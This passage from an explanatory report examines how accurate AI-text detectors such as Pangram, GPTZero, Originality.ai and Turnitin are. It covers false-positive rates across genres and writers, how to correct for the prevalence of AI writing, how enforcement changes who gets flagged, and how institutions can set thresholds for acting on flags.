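In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) studied fluency without comparing different groups of people. They ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers and on versions of the same manuscripts corrected by native-speaking editors. On the original manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple measure of word predictability. Four such measures flagged nearly every manuscript, so their default thresholds were useless for this kind of text.

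The editors' corrections reduced false flags for some detectors but not others, which is evidence against limited English as the main cause. After editing, the share of manuscripts flagged fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with the classifier MAGE but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with FastDetectGPT. Whether fluent English protects a writer therefore depends on the detector. The 0.0% rate for Binoculars shows that a detector can use perplexity without flagging non-native writers, but a test on human manuscripts cannot measure how much AI text it would catch at that threshold.

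*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the best evidence that current commercial detectors treat writers equally. It found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants to an American master's program. Those applicants probably write better English than many first-year students. Some detectors may no longer have the bias of 2023, but there is little evidence that they treat weaker writers of English equally.

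### Commercial detectors by genre and length

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres, and matching passages written by four language models. The table gives the false-positive rates.

| Genre | Mean length in words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
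|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |

The rate at which detectors flag human writing varies much more between tools than between genres. Someone who tries a free classifier built to recognise GPT-2 and someone who pays for a current product could reasonably form opposite views of AI detection.

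Short texts are harder to classify. On human-written passages of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero flagged about 3% of both Amazon and restaurant reviews, while Pangram flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews. Neither tool flagged any news passages of this length, but there seem to have been only nine. Jabarian and Imas could not include Originality.ai in this comparison because it did not score some of the short passages.

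The rates in the table slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each tool and genre that best separated the human and AI passages in the same data. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, settings an ordinary user could not know to choose. With every threshold set at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. But Originality.ai also missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 at this threshold, while GPTZero missed less than 3% of any model's passages. At a prevalence of 1%, GPTZero's error rates imply that about 58% of its flags would be correct.

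A more recent test by Epoch AI used each tool's own verdict at its default setting. It included 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022, by 99 established writers of blogs, fiction and science. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%).

Sixteen of those 19 false positives were among the 165 fiction passages, a rate of 10%. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai had flagged 0.3% of the excerpts from novels. The two tests used different software versions, thresholds and fiction. The novels dated from before 2000, while Epoch AI used writers of short fiction with online archives. A publisher relying on the earlier figure to screen short stories could have wrongly flagged about 40 times as many authors as expected.

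Epoch AI also asked three language models to write 297 passages from a prompt of a few words. Pangram caught all of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. For another 297 passages, the researchers showed the models five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Of these, Pangram missed 30 (10%), GPTZero 32 (11%) and Originality.ai 53 (18%). Scientific writing was the hardest genre, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated an author.

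These results give a rough estimate of the overlap, which cannot exceed the sum of a detector's false-positive rate and its miss rate. For Pangram on basic prompts, both rates were zero, so at 500 words the writing of these 99 authors barely overlaps with the models' default style. For imitations, the two rates add up to 10%, so the overlap in this sample may be as high as 10%, or lower if a better detector could catch some of what Pangram missed.

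Programs that rewrite AI text to evade detection can have a larger effect, though the results conflict. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer passages after StealthGPT rewrote them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Karr and colleagues used Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed about 96% or more of the rewritten abstracts.

### What zero errors proves

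If a detector has a false-positive rate of p, the chance that it flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no false flags can therefore say with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For Epoch AI's 495 passages, the limit is about 0.6%. But the rule assumes that the passages are independent, and each of the 99 authors supplied five. If a writer's style triggers the detector, it may flag all five of that writer's passages, so after four clean passages by one person, a fifth adds little evidence. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either all or none of each author's passages, the test has only 99 independent results and the limit rises to about 3%.

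The correct figure is presumably somewhere in between. If the correlation between verdicts on the same author's passages were 0.25, the 495 passages would be equivalent to about 250 independent ones, and the limit would be 1.2%. Originality.ai's errors may be clustered in the same way, since its 16 false flags on fiction could have come from as few as four of the 33 fiction writers.

The difference matters when AI text is rare. If 1% of essays are AI-written, a detector that catches all of them has a precision of 63% at a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and 25% at a rate of 3%. A perfect score on 495 human passages is compatible with either precision, and with 100%.

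Jabarian and Imas report a stronger result for Pangram, which flagged none of 1,992 human-written passages at a threshold of 0.5. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the false positive rate, which would mean a precision of at least about 87% at 1% prevalence. Here too some passages may share an author, because half of them are excerpts from novels. All six collections are also public, and a detector trained on some of the same texts would have an unfair advantage.

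Do mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments in which a detector gave every one a score of zero. This sample is useful because universities screen student assignments, while most other tests use published or professional writing. With only 160 assignments, however, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is 1.9%, or higher if some students contributed more than one. A detector with a false-positive rate of exactly 1% would have a one in five chance of making no errors on the same test.

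### "Mixed" verdicts

GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "human", "AI" or "mixed". A "mixed" label means that the text was classified as partly written by a person and partly by a machine. An instructor who treats this label as evidence of AI use will falsely flag many more human-written texts.

Isley and colleagues measured how often Pangram and GPTZero flag human writing by running both tools on admissions essays from 2020 to 2022. Pangram's false-positive rate was 0.1% or less in each year when only "AI" verdicts counted as flags, and between 1.4% and 2.8% when "mixed" verdicts also counted. GPTZero's rate was between 0.1% and 0.3% when only high-confidence "AI" verdicts counted, and between 1.0% and 1.6% when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted.

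Epoch AI saw no "mixed" verdicts on its 495 human passages. At the lowest of Pangram's yearly rates for admissions essays, there would have been about seven. The difference could be because the passages came from professional writers or because Epoch AI used a newer version of Pangram.

### Writing from before and after ChatGPT

Nearly every test described above uses old human writing, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it difficult to be sure that a newer text is human. So the tests may not represent how people write now. People who read a lot of AI prose might pick up its habits, and many use AI to correct or translate their own work.

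Karr and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025, in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither tool flagged any of the older abstracts. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Karr and colleagues do not call these flags false positives, because nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI.

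The share of abstracts flagged varied widely by discipline. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6% in theology, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%. Karr and colleagues point out that long words and academic vocabulary go with higher scores, and warn that detectors may treat disciplines unequally. But neither tool flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If theology's normal vocabulary were enough to trigger a flag, the tools should have flagged some of these too. It seems more likely that many of the flagged authors had used AI, at least for editing, although a change in how theologians write would fit the data equally well.

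Even if every one of those authors had used AI, they may have used it only to edit abstracts they wrote themselves. Karr and colleagues asked the language model Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of the original abstracts without showing it the papers. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers had asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes further than correcting grammar.

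A similar experiment used letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors classified 97–100% of the original letters as human but flagged 75–85% after ChatGPT had polished them, according to the summary by Du and Koga (2025) in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, add that the share was similar for American authors and authors from three Asian countries where English is not the main language.

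The meaning of a false-positive rate depends on what counts as human writing. A detector that flags almost no old essays may flag half or more of the students who polish their own drafts with AI, even if their university allows it. Accusing these students of not writing their essays would be false, although AI did change the wording. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that AI editing instead made essays less likely to be flagged, so advice to students from that period may now be harmful.

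### Vendors' figures and independent tests

Pangram and GPTZero both advertise false-positive rates below 1%. Independent tests on writing from before ChatGPT mostly support these claims. The table counts only verdicts of "AI" and excludes very short texts, which are treated as a separate category.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
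| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 writers | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 research abstracts | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |

The exceptions were reviews of fewer than 50 words, where both tools falsely flagged more than 1%. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its software, and Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its software. Neither arrangement seems to have led to a favourable paper, since Karr and colleagues argue strongly against relying on detectors.

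Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, is harder to assess. Its *What is AI writing detection?* gives a false-positive rate of less than 1% for whole documents. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that this rate applies to documents with more than 20% AI writing, and that the company checked it on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT was released. A human-written document contains no AI writing, so the 20% must refer to the software's score, which means Turnitin is claiming that fewer than one in 100 human-written documents scores above 20%. Turnitin later said in Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* that it does not report scores below 20%.

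Flags on single sentences are less reliable. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin puts its false-positive rate for sentences at 4%. At that rate, an honest essay of 50 sentences would have two highlighted on average, well short of the 20% needed for a reported score. An honest essay exceeds 20% only if the errors cluster, which can happen. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that the company changed its method to reduce false positives in introductions and conclusions.

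Turnitin's estimate is based on 800,000 documents, so chance has almost no effect on it. A bigger concern is whether those documents resemble what students submit now. Within weeks of the launch, the company acknowledged that real-world use was giving different results from its laboratory tests. "Less than 1%" is also too vague for a university where AI use is rare. If 1% of essays are AI-written, then even if the software catches all of them, nearly half of all flags are wrong at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and about one in eleven at a rate of 0.1%. Independent tests could show which rate is closer to the truth, but Turnitin declined Bloomberg's request to test its service.

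## When prevalence changes, and how to estimate it

A detector's flags become more or less reliable as the prevalence of AI writing changes, even if its software stays the same. If a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, 48% of its flags are correct when AI wrote 1% of the essays it screens, and 99% are correct when AI wrote 60%. In both cases, a student who wrote their own essay has a 1% chance of being flagged.

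In a prevalence shift, the target becomes more or less common while the detector's error rates stay the same. A change in the items themselves is a different problem because it alters the error rates too. If more students hand in essays written by the same chatbots and everyone else writes as before, only the prevalence changes. If honest students start to polish their drafts with AI, the false-positive rate may rise. If students who hand in chatbot essays switch to a newer model or use software that disguises AI text, the sensitivity may fall. A user can adjust for a prevalence shift with Bayes' theorem, but needs new tests to find out how the error rates have changed.

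### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

Suppose a detector gives an essay a score of 98%, and that this really is a probability, which many such percentages are not. The developer calibrated it on equal numbers of human and AI texts, so AI wrote 98% of the texts in that collection that received this score. The score combines the evidence in the text with the prior odds in the calibration data. A user can divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

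corrected odds = reported odds × (new prior odds / prior odds in the calibration data)

A probability of 98% is odds of 49 to 1, and the prior odds in balanced data are 1 to 1. In a pool where AI wrote 1% of the texts, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 49 to 99, a probability of about 33%. At 10% prevalence the same score gives a probability of about 84%, and at 60% it gives almost 99%. The detector would have to report about 99.95% for an essay in the 1% pool to have a 95% probability of being AI-written.

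### Estimating prevalence from the share of flags

These corrections require an estimate of prevalence. The obvious candidate is the share of items that the detector flags, but this includes false flags and omits the synthetic items that the detector missed. Rogan and Gladen explained how to adjust for both in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If f is the share flagged, then

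f = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 5% of a university's essays. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the estimated prevalence is 0.04 / 0.89, or 4.5%. If the false-positive rate is 4%, the estimate is 0.01 / 0.86, or 1.2%. A test on 100 human essays might not distinguish the two rates, since it would produce about one false flag at a 1% rate and four at a 4% rate.

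The estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate here because nearly all the essays are human-written, so a small error in that rate accounts for a large part of the flags. If the detector had flagged 60% of the essays, the two false-positive rates would have given estimates of 66% and 65%, and the choice between them would have mattered little.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined a real case in which the target was common: security vulnerabilities in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The corrected estimate was 26.5%, because the false flags and the missed vulnerabilities almost cancelled out. If the same classifier had flagged 6% of the skills, the corrected estimate would have been only about 0.3%.

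When the share flagged is lower than the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which is meaningless, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Researchers may then report zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar, and the researchers set their estimate to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. That 3.2% is the model's measured false-positive rate, based on three errors on 94 pairs, so its true false-positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%. The paper's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty. The intervals also depend on the model making errors at the same rate on pairs of human reviews, which the 94 pairs did not include.

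A detector that flags nothing can't be used to estimate prevalence either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that found no defects in a batch of work by AI agents that handle transactions. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was therefore zero or less, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge's sensitivity on that batch was evidently zero, and using a higher figure measured elsewhere would not have corrected the estimate.

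False positives also make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose AI wrote 1% of the essays in one department and 3% in another. The detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 1.9% and 3.7%, so a threefold difference would look like a twofold one. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, notes that this dilution is worst when prevalence is low, and that a weak classifier can make the corrected interval too wide to be informative.

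The opposite happens when the false-positive rate differs between the groups. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimated how much of the text in papers on the preprint server arXiv was AI-generated. One of its methods, which infers the share of AI text in a whole collection from the collection's adjectives, attributed 13.1% of computer-science review papers from 2020 to 2022 to AI, but only 1.9% of other papers. Nearly all of this was presumably error, and Pangram flagged none of the papers it checked from those years. Without a separate correction for each group, the researchers would have found a large difference in AI use between the groups before ChatGPT existed.

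### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

The older papers let Elazar and Antoniak measure false positives on the same kind of writing they wanted to study. Isley and colleagues did the same with 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with at least five essays. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 application deadline, so the essays from 2020 to 2022 can serve as a control. The table counts only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts.

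| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with at least one flagged essay | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 21.8% | 45.1% | 56.1% |
| Share of essays flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 9.0% | 21.9% | 29.4% |

The control years show that false positives explain very little of the rise. Even with the highest control rate, 1.4%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for 2025 is at least 55% of applicants. Honest applicants made up practically all of those flagged in 2020, but with a 1.4% false positive rate they would make up only about 5% in 2023 and 1% in 2025. An admissions office would have been right to dismiss GPTZero's flags as mostly false in 2020, but that policy would have made no sense in 2025.

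This use of the control assumes that honest applicants still write much as they did before 2023. Some may have picked up habits from chatbots, but that would explain the whole increase only if the false-positive rate had risen from about 1% to more than 50%. A better objection is that GPTZero's "AI" label also covers human drafts that AI has rewritten, though the program prohibited such rewriting too.

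The choice of tool and of which verdicts to count affects the estimate more than false positives do. Pangram's "AI" verdicts give a 2025 estimate of 45.9% of applicants, while GPTZero's verdicts give 75.6% when "mixed" and less confident ones are included. One of the essay questions changed in 2023, and leaving that essay out lowers the main estimate from 56.1% to 50.4%. Isley and colleagues think their main estimate is probably too low because they excluded partial AI use and detectors miss some AI text.

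The program did not screen essays with detectors, but its staff formed their own suspicions. In an experiment, five admissions officers judged up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When the officers leaned towards "AI", their judgement matched GPTZero's classification 67.8% of the time. This figure depends on prevalence and can be corrected in the same way as scores. A lean towards "AI" would be right a little under half the time among the essays submitted in 2025, about 29% of which were AI-written, and about 17% of the time among those from 2023.

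Officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written them. The program also admitted fewer applicants with AI-written essays in 2023 and 2024. After the researchers adjusted for differences between applicants, each such essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower. An honest applicant whose style arouses suspicion could therefore face some of the same penalty even if no one accuses them.

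### AI text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied the same idea to a much more varied pool. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, an open archive of the public web, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of text and looked for text that AI had generated or edited. They scored every page with an open version of Pangram and also ran Binoculars on the pages with English text.

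The control pages came from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022. The researchers had chosen thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate on human-written benchmark texts, but the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of the English-only control pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false flags clustered within websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to site templates rather than the prose.

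Visokay and colleagues also checked that the flagged pages did not contain early AI text. They ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 control pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged.

On RAID, the open model caught 72% of English AI texts. With that sensitivity and the benchmark false-positive rate of 1%, the Rogan–Gladen formula would absurdly imply that about 39% of bilingual pages from before 2022 contained AI text.

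Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the same correction. For each detector, their model estimates a false-positive rate that depends on a page's language, length, domain type and position in the web's link network. It takes sensitivity from benchmarks and weights the results to represent all eligible pages in the archive. It also combines the two detectors, whose false flags on the control pages rarely overlapped.

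They estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varied widely:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
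| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
| .edu domains | 6.1% |
| .gov domains | 5.8% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |

The share of flags that are correct therefore varies across the web. The open Pangram model wrongly flagged 5.2% of English control pages on .com domains and 3.4% on .gov domains. If it catches 72% of AI pages on both, roughly 85% of its flags are correct on .com pages but only 57% on .gov pages, despite the lower false-positive rate. On bilingual pages, most of its flags would be wrong even though a fifth of the pages contain AI text.

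The interval around 23.6% understates the uncertainty. There are no control pages after 2021, so a rise in flags could mean that AI text became more common or that the detector got worse at recognising human text. The main model assumes that error rates changed once, after the control period. Other versions that made this assumption and let prevalence vary over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in error rates gave 27.7%, but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift the researchers allowed.

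The figure for pages without English is especially uncertain. Only one detector scored them, and it caught 36% of AI texts on a benchmark of non-English texts. The benchmark's AI texts came from models of around 2023 and included none in French, Spanish or Japanese.

### Uploads, streams and listeners

Other estimates for the web range from 10% to nearly half, partly because they use different denominators. According to Visokay and colleagues, the research company Graphite counted English-language articles and found that nearly half were mainly AI-generated, while the Pew Research Center counted English pages of all kinds and reported 10%. Visokay and colleagues calculate that if they included pages with little text, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages, which is closer to Pew's figure but still above it.

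Music shows more clearly how prevalence depends on the denominator. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a press release from the streaming service Deezer, reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up less than half a percent of all streams.

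A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be right about 99% of the time when it flagged an upload on a peak day, but only between 48% and 74% of the time when it flagged a track being played. Deezer's own detector may well be better than this, but the press release gives no error rates. A company that wants to label tracks in listeners' queues should not rely on a precision figure from uploads.

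Counting people gives a different prevalence figure again. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. Counts of "at least one" are sensitive to false positives. If a detector wrongly flags one human track in 1,000, a person with 500 human tracks and no AI music has a 39% chance of being counted.

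All three figures are useful, but for different purposes. The share of uploads matters to whoever screens new tracks, while the share of streams matters more to someone dividing up royalties. Rates and totals also have different uses. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing the amount of AI-generated text in them. Elazar and Antoniak found that review papers did have a higher rate of AI text, but other kinds of papers were so much more common that they included almost six times as many AI-generated papers.

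### How enforcement changes who is flagged

The detector itself can also change prevalence. Once people know that a flag has consequences, some will stop using AI and others will learn to hide it. Both responses raise the share of innocent people among those flagged.

The table is based on 1,000 essays, 100 of them initially AI-written, and the detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. In the third column, four in five AI users stop using AI. In the last column, the same number instead use a program to disguise their AI text, and the detector catches only 4% of the disguised essays. That is about the highest detection rate for either detector when Karr and colleagues tested such a program.

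| Per 1,000 essays | Before enforcement | Most AI users stop | Most AI users hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 18 | 21 |
| False flags | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are false | 9% | 35% | 30% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate of prevalence | 10% | 2% | 2% |

The number of honest students flagged barely changes, but their share of all flagged students rises from about one in eleven to about one in three. The students still caught are also likely to be less careful rather than intent on deceiving. A disciplinary committee that learned to trust flags in the first year could be wrong much more often in the second.

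The university would not see this in its own figures. Whether students stop using AI or hide it, the number of flags falls from 99 to about 30 and the Rogan–Gladen estimate falls to about 2%. When students hide their AI use, the estimate is wrong because it still assumes a sensitivity of 90%. An administrator could easily report that enforcement had cut AI use by four fifths when AI use had not changed.

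There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are. The applicants whom Isley and colleagues studied had no flags to avoid, so the 56% figure may not apply to a program that screens essays and announces it. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and withholds royalties for fraudulent streams, which gives uploaders a reason to evade its detector. Yet the share of uploads it identifies as AI-generated still grew from 28% in September 2025 (Deezer, 2025) to 44% the following April. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) credits these measures with keeping AI tracks' share of streams low. That is plausible, but the company offers no comparison with a service that lacks such measures, and its figures cannot include the tracks its detector misses.

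To tell deterrence from evasion, a university needs evidence that does not depend on the detector, such as an anonymous survey or a sample of essays written under supervision. Students may not admit to AI use even in an anonymous survey.

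## Thresholds, repeated screening and second opinions

With an estimate of prevalence, a university can work out how likely a flag is to be correct. Whether that is likely enough to justify an accusation depends on how bad it would be to accuse an honest student compared with letting an AI-written essay pass.

### When to act on a flag

Let p be the probability that AI wrote a flagged essay, C_F the cost of a false accusation and C_M the cost of missing an AI-written essay. An accusation is false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Letting the essay pass has an expected cost of p × C_M. An accusation has the lower expected cost only if

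p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, any probability above 50% that the content is synthetic is enough to justify an accusation. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the probability must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His maxim suggests a ratio of about ten, though nobody can measure exactly how bad each mistake is.

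The odds that a flag is correct must exceed C_F / C_M. If that ratio is ten, the probability that the flag is correct must exceed 91%. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 90. At a prevalence of 10%, its flag turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 10 to 1, which only just reaches the threshold. At a prevalence of 1%, the probability that the flag is correct is only 48%. Reaching the threshold would then require a likelihood ratio of 990, which at the same sensitivity means a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, or one false flag per 1,100 honest essays.

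A milder response needs less certainty. If an unnecessary conversation with an honest student is a tenth as bad as a miss, the university should talk to the student whenever the probability that the work is synthetic exceeds 9%. A flag that is right 48% of the time would then justify a conversation but not a charge.

The same costs determine the best threshold for a detector that gives scores. If every flag led to an accusation, the expected cost per essay would be C_F × (1 − π) × FPR for false accusations plus C_M × π × (1 − TPR) for misses. The threshold that minimises this sum is the one that maximises

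TPR − k × FPR, where k = (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π) / π

For their main results, Jabarian and Imas chose thresholds that maximise Youden's J, which is TPR − FPR (the case k = 1). At 1% prevalence, these thresholds would be right for a university only if missing an AI essay were 99 times as bad as accusing an honest student.

### Capping the false-positive rate

Jabarian and Imas also propose a simpler method, which they call a policy cap. An institution decides what share of human writing it is willing to flag and sets each detector's threshold to stay within that limit on a sample of human texts. It then compares how much AI text the detectors miss. This requires no estimate of prevalence and avoids the problem that a score of 0.5 means different things in different detectors. *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, an article about the research from their business school, Chicago Booth,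 gives 0.5% as an example of a strict cap.

The table shows the share of AI passages that each detector missed under two caps. The ranges cover four language models.

| Detector | Missed at a 1% cap | Missed at a 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.05–0.3% | 0.1–0.35% |
| Originality.ai | 0.4–14% | 0.8–23% |
| GPTZero | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 99–100% | 100% |

GPTZero goes from catching nearly all AI text to catching none because almost all its scores are close to 0 or 1. It flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages presumably scored about as high as most of the AI text, and no threshold could exclude them without excluding the AI text too. Originality.ai benefits from a threshold chosen to cap false positives. It missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages at a threshold of 0.5, but only 14% under a 1% cap.

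A cap limits each honest student's risk, but it does not control the share of flags that are false. The next table is for a hypothetical detector that catches every AI essay.

| Prevalence | Precision at a 0.5% false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate at which 91% of flags are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 67% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 91% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 96% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 10% |

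A university that keeps to a 0.5% cap can still accuse mostly innocent people if AI use is rare. At 50% prevalence, the cost rule alone would allow the university to accuse one honest student in ten, because the AI users it caught would outnumber the honest students it accused by ten to one. Many people would think it unfair for an honest student's risk of accusation to rise because classmates cheat. A university can avoid both problems by applying the cap and the cost rule together. With these numbers, the cost rule is stricter below a prevalence of about 5% and the cap is stricter above it.

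The reliability of a cap on false flags also depends on the texts used to set it. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, but with 1,992 human passages, a single false flag is already a rate of 0.05%. A threshold also may not carry over to other kinds of writing, as Visokay and colleagues found with web pages.

### Forty essays per student

A cap on the rate per essay does not limit the risk per student to the same figure. If a detector wrongly flags each honest essay with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false flag in n essays is

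1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A student who submits 40 essays during a degree has an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once if the false-positive rate is 0.5%, and a 33% chance if the rate is 1%. To keep that chance below 1% over the whole degree, the false-positive rate per essay would have to be about 0.025%.

The calculation changes if false flags cluster on the same writers. The table compares three ways a 0.5% false-positive rate could be spread over 10,000 honest students with 40 essays each.

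| | Same 0.5% rate for everyone | 10% rate for one student in 20, zero for the rest | One student in 200 always flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Students with at least one | 1,820 | 490 | 50 |
| Students with at least two | 170 | 460 | 50 |

When false flags cluster on the same students, fewer students are falsely flagged, but those students look like repeat offenders. A university might decide to ignore a first flag and act on a second. This spares more than nine in ten of the honest students who would otherwise be in trouble if the detector's errors are independent, but very few if one student in 20 has a style that the detector often mistakes for AI. A second flag on the same student is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, unless the university knows that the detector's errors do not depend on who the writer is.

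The admissions study provides some evidence on this, because each applicant submitted about five essays. Isley and colleagues report false-positive rates per essay and per applicant for the years before ChatGPT. The table uses their broadest definitions of a flag, which include "mixed" verdicts and, for GPTZero, less confident ones. The last column applies the formula above to five essays.

| | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag | Expected if errors were independent |
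|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, 2020 | 1.4% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| GPTZero, 2021 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| GPTZero, 2022 | 1.6% | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| Pangram, 2020 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Pangram, 2021 | 1.6% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Pangram, 2022 | 2.8% | 11.9% | 13.2% |

The applicant rates are only slightly below what independence predicts, so most of the falsely flagged applicants had just one flagged essay. If the detectors had flagged either all or none of each applicant's essays, the first two columns would be equal.

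However, five essays are too few to rule out clustering. Suppose 14% of the 2020 applicants had a false-positive rate of 10% and everyone else had a rate of zero. GPTZero would have flagged 5.7% of applicants, which is not much more than one standard error below the actual 6.4%. But over 40 essays, about 43% of honest writers would be falsely flagged at least once if errors were independent, compared with about 14% if they clustered in this way.

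Isley and colleagues chose their definition of AI use based on the rate per applicant. Of the six definitions they considered, only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts and Pangram's "AI" verdicts kept that rate below 1% on average. Any institution that screens the same people repeatedly would do well to choose its definition the same way.

### Adding a second detector

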